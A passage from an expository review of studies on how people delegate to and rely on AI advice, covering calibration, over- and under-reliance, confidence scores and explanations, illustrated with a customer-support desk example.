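That success rate excludes the questions people keep for themselves, which also count toward the team's score. Suppose the user of the weaker model does the calculus herself with success rate *h*. Together they get (1 + 2*h*) / 3 of the questions right, while the user who gives everything to the stronger model gets 2/3. The team with the stronger model does worse only if *h* is above one half. With *h* = 0.6, the team with the weaker model scores 73% and the team with the stronger one 67%. If the stronger model's user had known to keep the single-variable problems, her team would have scored 87%.

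The reversal for GPT-4 is based on predictions of what people would delegate, not on tasks they handed over, and it concerns models from 2024 or earlier. More capable models make fewer mistakes overall, but researchers have to test again, for each generation of models, whether people can guess where the remaining ones will be.

### Knowing one's own success rate

General impressions also affect how people judge their own chances. In *Believing vs. Achieving*, Spitzer and Holstein (2026) asked 240 people to predict whether individuals earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants could make each prediction themselves or delegate it to an AI. Before starting, they rated their own ability and the AI's in general, then rated both again for each case. The general ratings influenced the case-by-case ratings even when participants had information about the data or the AI, and participants' opinions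 of their own ability were particularly hard to shift.

Participants also rated the AI more highly on individual cases than they had in general, which Spitzer and Holstein call "AI optimism". This optimism is relative to participants' own earlier opinion, so it isn't necessarily an error. If they had underrated the AI at first, the higher ratings could have been more accurate.

Judging whether people's self-confidence is too high or too low requires comparing it with their results. *Are You Really Sure?* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2024) used expected calibration error. This measure groups a person's answers by stated confidence, finds the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages those differences, giving larger groups more weight.

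Suppose an employee decides 100 refund requests. On 50 of them she says she is 90% sure, but she gets only 35 right, or 70%. On the other 50 she says she is 60% sure, and she gets 30 right, exactly as she expected. Her calibration error is

0.5 × |0.70 − 0.90| + 0.5 × |0.60 − 0.60| = 0.10

If the agent is right 80% of the time on both groups and she knows it, she will keep the first 50 requests and delegate the rest. The team will get 35 + 40 = 75 right, five fewer than the 80 the agent would get alone, even though her belief about the agent is correct.

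In the first of Ma and colleagues' three studies, 94 people also predicted incomes. They gave an answer and a confidence level, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final decision. Those with a larger calibration error made more wrong decisions both when the AI was right (a correlation of 0.40) and when it was wrong (0.34). Ma and colleagues interpret this as linking poor self-knowledge to poor reliance. But someone who is bad at predicting incomes will also make more wrong decisions of both kinds, and may well have a larger calibration error. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that these measures of reliance depend partly on how well people do on their own.

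They also compared people's confidence with the outcome of each decision, and counted a mismatch when someone was confident but wrong, or unsure but right. People made more final errors after a mismatch. Like the usual definition of over-reliance, this measure depends on how each decision turned out. If someone is right on 90% of the answers she is 90% sure of, her confidence is accurate, but one in ten of those answers will still count as a mismatch.

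The second study tested three ways to make people's self-confidence more accurate. Its 241 participants predicted incomes without any AI. One group had to say why their answer might be wrong before they stated their confidence. Another could bet up to ten coins on each answer. A third group first practised on 20 cases, learning after each one whether they had been right and whether their confidence had been too high or too low, and then saw a chart of their confidence against their accuracy. A control group did none of this.

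All three methods made people's predictions more accurate. Arguing against one's own answer and practising with feedback also reduced calibration error, but betting did not clearly do so. Arguing against one's own answer was tiring, and participants found it more complicated. The control group had the worst calibration, yet its members were more satisfied that their confidence was appropriate than people in the two groups whose calibration improved. Asking staff whether they judge their own work well is therefore unlikely to identify those who need help.

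Ma and colleagues chose feedback for their third study, in which 117 people made predictions with an AI that displayed its confidence. Those who had practised with feedback were better calibrated, made more accurate final decisions and rejected correct advice less often, though they accepted wrong advice about as often as before. They did not agree with the AI significantly more or less often than the others, but when they disagreed with it, they more often went with whichever side was more confident. In Guo and colleagues' terms, their discrimination seems to have improved, but not their level of reliance.

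Some of the improvement may have come from learning about incomes rather than from better self-knowledge. The feedback session also showed people the correct answers to practice cases, and the comparison group had no such session. The difference hardly matters for a support desk, where staff who review their graded replies alongside their stated confidence would get both benefits, but it does matter for correcting self-confidence on tasks that nobody can grade.

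### Choosing between two AI agents

People choosing between two AI agents don't have to compare a machine with themselves. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) gave 267 people such a choice. Each participant first chose between two lotteries 13 times, then wrote instructions explaining how they liked to choose. One agent received the choices and the other the instructions. Both agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

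Participants then decided which agent should choose for them in 13 new pairs of lotteries. Later they chose from the same pairs themselves, without knowing that the researchers would use their answers to score the agents. An agent was right when it predicted what the person chose. The agent with the past choices was right 74% of the time, and the agent with the instructions 71%.

Most people (82%) delegated to the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, but their beliefs were inaccurate. Excluding ties, only 56% picked the agent that did better, which is not clearly different from guessing. Those who picked the agent given their instructions thought it was better, but on average it was worse. Those who picked the agent given their past choices were right on average about which was better, but greatly overestimated the difference.

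The agent with the past choices did better for 46% of participants and worse for 28%. If everyone had picked it, about 62% of the choices that weren't ties would have been right. That is slightly better than participants did, even though they had read their own instructions and knew their own tastes.

The 82% figure may overstate how consistent people were. Ellis and Huang asked participants for their beliefs after the delegation decision, so some may have adjusted their estimates to justify their choice of agent, even though they earned 25 cents for each correct guess.

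The 56%, however, may understate how well people judged. A difference of 3 percentage points is less than one lottery in 13, so luck must often have decided which agent scored higher for a given person. Even someone who knew both agents' true success rates would often have picked the one that scored lower.

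## How closely people's reliance follows the AI's success

A wrong belief about an AI harms a team only when someone acts on it, so researchers record people's decisions and compare them with how often the AI was right. Gor and colleagues ran a trivia tournament that produced 387 responses on buzzer questions, with about 150 mutings, and 1,440 answers on questions with visible AI suggestions.

The eight teams that gained from muting got 79% of the points that a policy with perfect foresight would have gained, although only 9% of all mutings came at the ideal moment. Muting a weak agent two questions late may make little difference, because the agent may buzz wrongly only once in that time or not at all. The 79% is an estimate, since nobody can know whether a player would have answered correctly if an AI had not buzzed first.

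Most of the badly timed mutings were late, but 18% were early, by an average of 9.8 questions in a game of 20. The ninth team, a strong one, muted so readily that it lost points its AI teammates would have won. Gor and colleagues conclude that over-reliance was the more frequent error in delegation and under-reliance the more severe. They also report that the average muting came 3.4 questions too early, which does not fit their other figures. If 18% of mutings were early by an average of 9.8 questions, the overall average could be at most 1.8 questions early. The frequencies are therefore easier to trust than the claim about severity.

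When teams could see the AI's answers, their accuracy rose from 42.8% on their own first answers to 81.7% on their final answers after discussion. A randomly chosen AI teammate was right 59.4% of the time, and someone who always knew which of the two AI teammates to believe would have been right 77.6% of the time. The teams therefore achieved complementary performance, meaning they did better than either the people or the AI teammates could alone.

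The rates of missed and misleading advice, 3.9% and 1.7%, come to about 39 missed correct answers and 11 cases of being misled. Of the 39, about 20 occurred in just 31 cases where one AI repeated the team's wrong answer while the other had the right one. About 8 of the 11 occurred where neither AI backed the team's correct answer. More than half of all the errors therefore happened when the AIs' agreement or disagreement pointed the wrong way. (The rates are approximate, because the cases behind them add up to more than 1,440.)

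Trivia may make this kind of judgement unusually easy, because players often recognise a name when they hear it, even if they couldn't recall it. A staff member reading a draft about an unfamiliar refund rule may not be able to recognise the right answer in this way.

### Following wrong answers

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) found that people were much less discerning. They used puzzles that tempt people towards a wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball seems to cost 10 cents, but it costs 5.

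In the first experiment, 121 people worked on seven puzzles alone and 238 could consult GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, in a chat window. Hidden instructions made the model give either the right answer or the tempting wrong answer to each puzzle, chosen at random, with a short explanation. Those with access consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its right answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong answers 79.8% of the time.

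The second figure exaggerates the model's influence because someone who would have said 10 cents anyway counts as having followed the AI if they then read "10 cents" in the chat. Accuracy gives a better idea of the harm. People without the AI solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access to it solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. Both of these percentages include puzzles on which they never opened the chat.

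If the AI is right half the time, these figures average 51.3%, which is slightly better than working alone. For an AI with success rate *a*, and people who use it in the same way, the break-even point is where

71.0 × *a* + 31.5 × (1 − *a*) = 45.8

This gives *a* = 0.36. Access to the AI would have raised accuracy on average as long as the AI was right more than 36% of the time, even though people who asked for its answer followed it four out of five times when it was wrong.

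Shaw and Nave call the behaviour "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny. Wharton Executive Education (2026), in a summary for managers, presents it as part of a new theory in which AI is a third mode of thought, alongside intuition and deliberation. A simpler account fits the follow rates about as well. GPT-4o would probably have solved most of these puzzles without the hidden instructions, and participants had no warning that someone had sabotaged it, so many of those who followed it were not over-relying, given what they knew. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be the best choice.

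The participants' confidence is harder to justify. It averaged 77% with the AI and 65% without it, and it was not significantly lower among people who had received more wrong answers.

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, gave participants an AI that was almost always wrong. Across five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and let them decline to answer any question. They chose details that people rarely write about online, so that a language model would invent an answer. When money was not at stake, people without the AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 9.2% for people with access to it.

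The researchers selected questions that the AI gets wrong, so this 18-point drop measures how people respond to bad advice, not how much harm access to an AI typically does. The experiments used Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers found that newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google often answered most of the questions correctly and failed consistently only on the hardest.

Access to the AI also nearly stopped people from admitting ignorance. In the first two experiments, participants declined to answer 36% and 44% of the questions without the AI, and 6% and 3% with it. The result was similar in the last experiment, where the advice appeared automatically.

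Some versions paid 10 cents for a correct answer and took away 10 cents for a wrong one, so answering was worthwhile only with a better than 50% chance of being right. In one of these experiments, participants without the AI answered 27% of the questions correctly and declined 41%, losing about half a cent per question on average. Those with the AI answered 16% correctly and declined 8%, losing about 6 cents per question. Their choice to answer was still consistent with what they believed. In an earlier experiment with the same payments, people with the AI reported an average confidence of 73.5 out of 100, and answering would have been the right choice if their chance of being correct had been that high.

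### Ignoring good automation

Studies of alarms and detection aids mostly find that people rely on them too little. Wiczorek and Meyer list several studies in which a person and an alarm system together were less sensitive than the system alone, because people kept doing themselves what the system did better.

Such disuse lowered the scores of Wiczorek and Meyer's students, who sorted good products from faulty ones. The good aid was right 90% of the time, and the students had practised with it on 80 products, with feedback after each one. Those who then worked without feedback reached a sensitivity of 2.0, which corresponds to about 84% correct if they made both kinds of error equally often. Students gained ten points for each correct decision and lost ten for each wrong one. Over 200 products, 84% correct earns about 1,360 points, whereas copying the aid would have earned about 1,600.

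The students trusted the good aid about as much as their own work, although the aid was clearly better. This overconfidence doesn't seem to explain how much they relied on the aid, because students with more self-confidence did not rely on it any less, while those with more trust in it relied on it more. For this reason, and because other students used the poor aid, Wiczorek and Meyer doubt that people decide whether to rely on an aid by comparing their trust in it with their self-confidence.

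People under-rely on newer AI as well as older automation. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, a 2025 paper, examines how people respond when an AI is confident that someone has done wrong. A support desk could face the same problem with fraud flags, since an employee may hesitate to accuse a customer based only on an AI's judgment. The employee may even be right to hesitate if a false accusation does more damage than a missed fraud. They would then be rejecting the flag because of the stakes rather than because they distrust the detector.

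### Pairs that beat both members

People do sometimes combine an AI's judgement with their own very effectively. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, describe an experiment that used the same interface, the same kind of participants and an equally accurate AI on different tasks, including these two:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with the AI |
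|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

On the bird images, people's accuracy rose nine points, to 90%, with help from an AI that was less accurate than they were. If people and the AI made their mistakes independently, at least one of them would have been right on about 95% of images (1 − 0.27 × 0.19), so 90% is close to the best anyone could do by choosing between their answers.

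People could have achieved the hotel-review result without being able to tell when the AI was right. Someone who followed the AI on a random 78% of reviews would also have scored 69% (0.55 + 0.78 × 0.18).

Vaccaro and colleagues collected 370 such comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To combine results measured in different units, they expressed each as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. On average, people with an AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). A manager in these settings who compared staff with and without the AI would usually have seen an improvement, and might not have noticed that one of the two would have done better alone.

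The average combines opposite results. Human-AI pairs beat both members when the person was better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the AI on it. Another possibility is that people favour their own judgement out of habit, which does little harm when they are better than the AI but a lot when they are worse. Both may be true. If people couldn't tell when to trust the AI, a pair would perform somewhere between its two members, so the gains when people were better must have come partly from people choosing well.

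More than 95% of the systems left the final decision to a person, and about 85% of the comparisons came from tasks with a fixed set of options. In tasks where people created something, such as text or images, the average was positive (*g* = 0.19), but with only 34 comparisons, the true average could be zero. Results varied far more between experiments than chance would explain, so the averages poorly predict results in any one workplace.

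These results describe the evidence up to mid-2023, mostly from systems that classify or predict. In *AutoAnalysis*, the same team (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) analyzed only generative AI, which produces text, images or code. The pattern was similar across 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier collection. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35).

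The second figure is based on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most experiments never tested the AI by itself. It looks worse than the −0.23 from 2024, but the margins of error overlap. Both analyses also use the scores themselves to pick the better member of each pair. When the two are close, luck partly determines which one scores higher, so this method slightly overstates the performance of the member picked.

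AI agents did the searching, screening and data extraction for the new analysis. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, which they describe as a sanity check, so some of the underlying numbers may be wrong. They also required peer review, and because that takes time, many of the experiments probably tested models that companies have since replaced. If newer models outperform people on more tasks and the older pattern holds, leaving the final decision to a person would lead to larger losses, but new experiments would have to test this.

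### Why the studies disagree

The shares of right and wrong AI answers that people accept differ greatly between experiments. The table adds the fake-review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, with results from the group that saw only the AI's verdicts.

| Experiment | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gor and colleagues, trivia | 96.1% | 1.7% | 94.4 |
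| Shaw and Nave, first experiment | 92.7% | 79.8% | 12.9 |
| Shaw and Nave, third experiment, no payment or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 7.6 |
| Shaw and Nave, third experiment, payment and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 34.5 |
| Schemmer and colleagues, verdict only | 29.6% | 28.1% | 1.5 |

The rows are not strictly comparable. The trivia and fake-review rates cover only cases where accepting the AI's answer could correct a mistake or introduce one. Shaw and Nave's rates cover everyone who consulted the chat, including people who would have reached the same answer alone.

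Some of the difference comes from whether people answer first. The trivia teams had to agree on an answer before they saw any suggestions, so they could compare the suggestions with their own answer. Shaw and Nave's participants could open the chat before thinking about the puzzle. But answering first is not enough, because the people judging hotel reviews also did this and could hardly tell the AI's right verdicts from its wrong ones. People can recognise a correct trivia answer when the name fits every clue, but nothing in a verdict of "fake" shows them that it is correct. Answering first can also entrench a mistake, as it did when an AI repeated a team's wrong answer.

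Payment and feedback together also helped people tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group, and accepted slightly more of its right ones. The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback, which also revealed that the AI was sometimes wrong.

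Marcoccia and colleagues varied only the financial stakes. Participants who could choose whether to consult the AI did so on about 4.5 to 4.9 of the six questions when money was at stake, compared with 5.3 to 5.4 when it wasn't. Across three experiments, the stakes also raised the share of correct answers among people with the AI, from 7–11% to 14–17%. But because the AI was nearly always wrong, anyone who became more suspicious of all advice would have improved, so the result doesn't show that money helps people tell good advice from bad.

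Time pressure may have the opposite effect. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, people with 30 seconds per puzzle accepted 67.4% of the AI's right answers and 72.3% of its wrong ones, showing no sign that they could tell them apart. People without a time limit did only slightly better, accepting 80.3% of the right answers and 74.6% of the wrong ones, and the difference between the groups could be due to chance.

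Expertise affects both errors. The trivia teams missed the AI's correct answer 16.9% of the time when they were confident in a wrong answer and 1.1% of the time when they were unsure of it. They abandoned a right answer 8.8% of the time when they were unsure of it and 1.3% of the time when they were confident, though the 8.8% comes from only 34 cases. Some of the strongest teams relied on the AI too little and some of the weakest relied on it too much, while teams in the middle struck the best balance. Practice with the AIs also helped. When the two AIs disagreed, teams picked the right one 27% of the time early in the tournament and 75% of the time later.

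On longer pieces of work, expertise may determine whether people notice that anything is wrong. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) gave 20 professionals half an hour to use a coding agent on a task from a real hiring test. They had to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company, but the data did not record who had left. Without guidance, the agent invents a label for "likely to leave" from some of the data and then predicts that label from the same data. This gives an accuracy above 90%, which does not show whether the model can predict who will leave.

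Eleven of the 20 submissions contained this flaw. People who delegated more finished more of the task but were also more likely to submit invalid work. Those with more expertise in data science more often broke the problem into parts and questioned the agent's assumptions, and they finished less of the task. Participants' trust in the agent was unrelated to the quality of their work, and their stated willingness to delegate was only weakly related to how much they delegated. The study had only 20 people and one task, so these findings need testing in larger studies.

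Which habits work best also depends on how accurate the AI is compared with the person. *Beyond AI advice* points out that someone advised by a much weaker AI needs to be generally sceptical but also able to spot the rare cases where the AI is right and they are wrong. With a much stronger AI, the same scepticism leads to many avoidable errors. Participants in the film experiments would have done best by ignoring the AI, and Wiczorek and Meyer's students by copying the good aid. Accepting half of the AI's answers would therefore be over-reliance in the film experiments and under-reliance with the good aid.

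### Which error is more common

Researchers who worry most about over-reliance can point to the puzzle and film experiments, where people accepted false answers and became more confident. Professionals make similar errors. Gor and colleagues cite a medical imaging study in which physicians changed correct diagnoses to match an AI's wrong suggestion. The case for concern is strongest when an AI writes fluently on every subject, because its wrong answers look much like its right ones.

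The evidence for under-reliance comes from the alarm studies, the losses Vaccaro and colleagues found when the AI was better than the human, and a review, also cited by Gor and colleagues, that found under-reliance more common than over-reliance across human-AI systems. Gor and colleagues also mention judges who ignored helpful bail recommendations. Even Marcoccia and colleagues note that people usually move only about a third of the way towards an adviser's opinion, when moving halfway would make them more accurate.

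Part of the dispute is about counting. The number of errors of each kind depends on how often the AI is right as well as on how people behave. Suppose people always reject 7.3% of right answers and accept 79.8% of wrong ones, as in Shaw and Nave's first experiment. Out of 100 answers they consult, they will make these errors:

| AI's success rate | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
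|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.7 | 39.9 |
| 70% | 5.1 | 23.9 |
| 90% | 6.6 | 8.0 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 4.0 |

When the AI succeeds about 92% of the time, accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones are equally common errors. Above that rate, people who accept four fifths of all wrong answers still make more errors by rejecting right ones. An experiment whose AI fails half the time will therefore find mostly over-reliance, though the same people could show mostly under-reliance with a very accurate AI. The table is only a guide to the direction, because people's habits would probably change somewhat as they got to know the AI.

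The more common error isn't necessarily the more harmful one. When a staff member rejects a correct draft and writes an equally good reply, the desk loses only her time, but when she accepts a wrong draft that she could have corrected, a customer gets a wrong answer.

The lead is also more likely to notice over-reliance than under-reliance. Customers may complain when her staff send a wrong draft, but when staff discard a correct draft and write their own reply, the customer is satisfied and nobody learns that the draft was right. If she judges her staff's reliance by complaints, she will miss the under-reliance unless someone also grades a sample of the discarded drafts.

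## Telling people how likely the AI is to be right

A lead who grades a sample of the agent's replies can tell her staff its overall success rate, which may correct a wrong belief about how well it does on average. A confidence score beside each ticket can help them judge which replies are more likely to be right. If they also find out afterwards which replies were right, they can learn for themselves how good the agent is and how far to trust its scores. An explanation can make a reply easier to check.

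### One figure for the whole queue

If a staff member guesses that the agent resolves 64% of tickets, telling her that the actual rate is 70% can correct her estimate, but it won't help her decide whether to rely on the agent more for account tickets or billing tickets.

An overall rate is also easy to misread in adoption, because the agent's accuracy affects the result only when it and the employee disagree. Suppose the agent is right about 70% of refund requests, she is right about 60%, and their mistakes are independent. Only the agent is right on 0.7 × 0.4 = 28% of requests, and only she is right on 0.3 × 0.6 = 18%, so when they disagree, the agent is right 28/46 = 61% of the time. She should still follow it if she can't tell the requests apart, but the case for doing so is weaker than if it were right in 70% of disagreements.

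The gap was wider in the first of three experiments in *The Persuasion Paradox* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked 27 students to solve visual puzzles, each a grid of shapes with one panel missing, and told them that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. The percentages in the paper imply that when a student's first answer differed from the AI's, the AI was right only 52% of the time. The 76% was also wrong for both of the models used, because it was a rough average of one that had solved 88% of such puzzles and another that had solved 62.5%. Each student used both models, one in each half of the experiment.

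Giving people more contextual information may not solve the problem. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024) studied how such information affects what people delegate in *Human Delegation Behavior in Human-AI Collaboration*. But in the later income experiment by Spitzer and Holstein, people who received it still relied on their general opinions.

### Scores before, results after

A confidence score estimates the AI's chance of being right on one task. If the support agent's scores are about 95% on account tickets and 45% on billing tickets, staff who resolve 65% of each type can see that they should hand over the account tickets and keep the billing tickets.

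In *Calibrating Users' Mental Models for Delegation to AI*, Taudien, Fuegener and colleagues (2022) let 560 participants delegate tasks to an AI. Some saw the AI's certainty score, some learned the outcome, some got both and some got neither. Getting both could improve the human-AI team's performance, people's delegation decisions and their trust in the AI. *Enhancing AI Use*, a journal article on the same two kinds of information, reports that people delegated more often and more effectively when they had both. Either one alone could be useless or even harmful.

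The article's explanation is that a score sets an expectation for a particular task, and the outcome then confirms or contradicts it. Staff who see only scores can't tell whether the agent succeeds on 90% of the tasks scored 90%. If they see only results, they learn the agent's average success rate, but a failure looks equally bad whether the agent had a 95% chance of success or a 50% chance. When they see both, they may notice that most failures come from tickets with low scores, and keep using the agent on the rest.

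People will learn slowly how often the AI is right at each level of confidence, because someone has to grade many replies at each level. A recent failure may also sway them more than it should.

Having both kinds of information is not enough if the scores are poor. In *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2023) had 135 people sort 192 distorted photographs into 16 categories, first alone and then with advice from one of three AIs. One AI was less accurate than people, one was about as accurate, and one was more accurate. About half the participants saw only the AI's top answer. The others saw all the options shaded green, with darker shades for higher confidence. Everyone learned the right answer after each photograph.

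Showing people the AI's confidence raised the odds of a correct final answer by 14% with the best AI, cut them by 23% with the worst, and had no clear effect with the middle one. Someone who would otherwise be right 70% of the time would be right about 73% of the time with the best AI and 64% with the worst.

The shading also changed how often people switched from their first answer. The odds of switching rose by 56% with the worst AI and fell by 30% with the best. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suspect that the worst AI's scores misled people, because those scores were also the least well calibrated, but the experiment can't separate the effect of bad scores from the effect of a bad AI. The shading also showed the AI's second and third choices, which the other participants never saw.

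### When the score is wrong

In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of inaccurate confidence scores by keeping the AI's accuracy fixed and changing only the confidence that people saw. In two experiments with 126 people each, participants decided whether photographs came from New York, Chicago or San Francisco, and could change their answer after seeing the AI's. People working alone were right about 65% of the time, and the AI was right 70% of the time for every participant. Its displayed confidence averaged 60% for a third of the participants, 70% for another third and 80% for the rest.

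In the first experiment, participants practised on ten photographs without learning the right answers. Only 29% of those with the underconfident AI recognised that its confidence was too low, and only 26% of those with the overconfident AI recognised that it was too high. Even with the answers, ten photographs would have been too few to judge whether the AI's confidence matched its accuracy.

In the second experiment, Li and colleagues told participants whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. They also gave feedback after each practice photograph and reported the AI's accuracy at the end of practice. About three quarters of those with a badly calibrated AI now described it correctly. The table shows what participants in both experiments did on the next 30 photographs, without feedback.

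| Average confidence shown | AI's advice adopted, not told | AI's advice adopted, told | Gain in accuracy, not told | Gain in accuracy, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40.5% | 44.9% | 6.5 points | 7.0 points |
| 70% (accurate) | 57.0% | 58.8% | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
| 80% (too high) | 69.6% | 46.1% | 7.2 points | 8.0 points |

Participants who didn't know the scores were inaccurate treated them as accurate. When the scores averaged 60%, the AI looked worse than the participants, although it was actually better, so they rejected too much correct advice. When the scores averaged 80%, they accepted too much wrong advice.

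Telling people that the AI was overconfident made them accept wrong advice less often, but they overcorrected. They adopted 46% of its advice, compared with 59% among people whose AI was equally accurate but showed confidence scores that matched its accuracy. They had lost trust in its answers as well as in its scores. People who learned that the AI was underconfident also trusted it less, although this should have raised their opinion of it. Li and colleagues suggest that people judge machines by social rules, so overconfidence looks like arrogance and underconfidence looks like a lack of skill.

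People who were told about the bad scores gained less than people who had good scores, but they did no worse than people who weren't told. The differences between those who were told and those who weren't, 0.5 and 0.8 points, could easily be due to chance.

The wording of the warning may have contributed. To explain overconfidence, Li and colleagues gave the example of an AI that claims 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as the real one. They didn't tell participants how much to subtract. If a desk knows that its agent's scores are 10 points too high, it would do better to lower the scores before staff see them than to attach a warning. (A vendor who wanted staff to accept more of its agent's work might have a reason to leave them high.)

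*Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger effect of misleading scores. The researchers gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles and scripted an AI to solve half of them. Each AI answer was labelled high, medium or low confidence. On eight puzzles the label matched the answer, with high confidence for a right answer or low confidence for a wrong one. On seven the label was misleading, and on the other five it was medium. Seeing the AI's answers raised participants' accuracy by 20 points on the puzzles with matching labels and by 2 points on those with misleading labels. Participants who were wrong usually stayed wrong when the AI's answer was right but labelled low confidence.

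Fregosi and colleagues call the eight cases calibrated and the seven miscalibrated based on whether the AI's confidence matched how each answer turned out, which is not what the words usually mean. The results show how strongly people follow a label, but not how useful a calibrated AI is, because nobody can know in advance which high-confidence answers will be wrong. Over the whole experiment, the labels hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Someone who ignored them and always took the AI's answer would have scored 50%, compared with about 26% for people working alone in a pilot study.

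### Explanations that people can check

Unlike a score, an explanation might help staff see what is wrong with a particular draft if it contains something they can compare with facts they already have.

Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, tested explanations of this sort. On each of 120 missions, 193 participants chose between two uninhabited vehicles. An automated aid recommended one, and was right on 65% of missions for some participants and 90% for others. A map showed hazards such as thunderstorms and how much each would delay a vehicle or raise its fuel use.

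Everyone saw the aid's final scores for each vehicle. Half the participants also saw which hazards the aid had counted and how much it had added or subtracted for each. If the map gave a delay of 14 minutes and the aid had added only 10, this half could spot the mistake by comparing the two numbers.

The extra detail made decisions faster and more accurate, and participants found the work less demanding. People tend to reject more correct advice from a less reliable aid and accept more wrong advice from a more reliable one. The detail removed the first difference but not the second. Gegoff and colleagues think people check less when an aid is nearly always right. That is often sensible, but people who don't read an explanation can't use it to catch a mistake.

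The explanations in Cohen and colleagues' first experiment were harder to use, and they made students more confident without making them more accurate. Students answered each visual puzzle alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw either a written explanation or a heatmap of the parts of the image that had influenced the AI. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the answer, and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, hardly changed when they saw the answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 after the explanation.

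In the second experiment, 100 students did ten puzzles each, in five groups of 20. One group had no AI. The other four saw an AI's answers, either alone or with a written explanation, a heatmap or the model's probability for each option. The AI was wrong on four of the ten puzzles. Cohen and colleagues counted a recovery when a student rejected a wrong answer and found the right one. Students with written explanations recovered from 16.2% of the AI's errors, compared with 37.5% for students with probabilities.

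These percentages represent 13 and 30 recoveries out of 80 chances in each group. The revised paper reports no statistically significant difference in recovery across the four groups that saw the AI's answers (*p* = 0.055, just above the usual limit of 0.05). An earlier version reported a highly significant difference, but its test also included the students without an AI and a computed policy with no participants of its own. The revised result doesn't show that the displays work equally well, because an experiment with 20 people in each group could have missed a real difference.

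The comparison also calls for caution because the written explanations came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the probabilities from a different model. The researchers chose separate puzzles for each group so that both models would be wrong four times, and some of the errors may have been easier to spot. Students with explanations also accepted more of the AI's right answers, 84.2% compared with 75.8%, which made up for most of the errors they missed. Overall, they were right 57.0% of the time, compared with 60.5% for students with probabilities.

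Students could also have gained more from the probabilities than they did. Cohen and colleagues calculated the accuracy of a rule that used the AI's answer when its top option was more than 10 points ahead of the next, and the student's answer otherwise. With the same 20 students, accuracy would have been 69.5%.

The order reversed in the third experiment, in which eighty students answered LSAT questions with an AI that was again right 60% of the time. Students who saw the AI's written explanations scored 72.5%, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only its answers, 47.0% for those who saw probabilities and 55.5% for those who saw explanations written by experts. Students with the AI's explanations also recovered from 47.5% of its errors, compared with 35.0% for students with probabilities. The paper reports the same statistical test result for recovery as for accuracy, which is probably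 a mistake, so the difference in accuracy is the safer finding.

One likely reason for the reversal is that an LSAT argument and its explanation are both in words, so a student can compare them directly. For a visual puzzle, the student has to turn the words back into shapes. Cohen and colleagues also asked the model to explain all four LSAT options, which gave students material for choosing an answer other than the model's, but to explain only its top answer for the puzzles. The LSAT probabilities were also less informative, because the model often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer. The experiments used different models as well, so we can't tell from them which of these differences caused the reversal.

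For a support desk, they suggest asking the AI agent to quote the refund rule it applied and the purchase date, both of which staff can look up, instead of asking it to argue that its decision is correct.

### Comparing both sides on each case

Even a perfect score gives staff only half of the comparison they need, because they may misjudge their own chances.

*Who Should I Trust* (Ma, Lei and colleagues, 2023) estimates a person's chance of being right on each case and compares it with the AI's confidence. The method first collects the person's decisions on a small number of cases and fits simple rules that reproduce them. The person then corrects any rules that don't match how they think. For each new case, the method finds similar past cases with known answers and calculates the share that the person's rules get right. If the rules get eight out of ten right, the estimate is 80%.

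In an experiment with 293 people, Ma and colleagues tried three ways of using the comparison. One showed people both estimates. The other two changed how and when the AI's recommendation appeared. They used people's tendency to stick with the first answer they see when the AI was more likely to be right, and pushed people to think for themselves when the person was. All three led to more appropriate trust than showing the AI's confidence alone, especially when the AI was wrong, and team performance improved.

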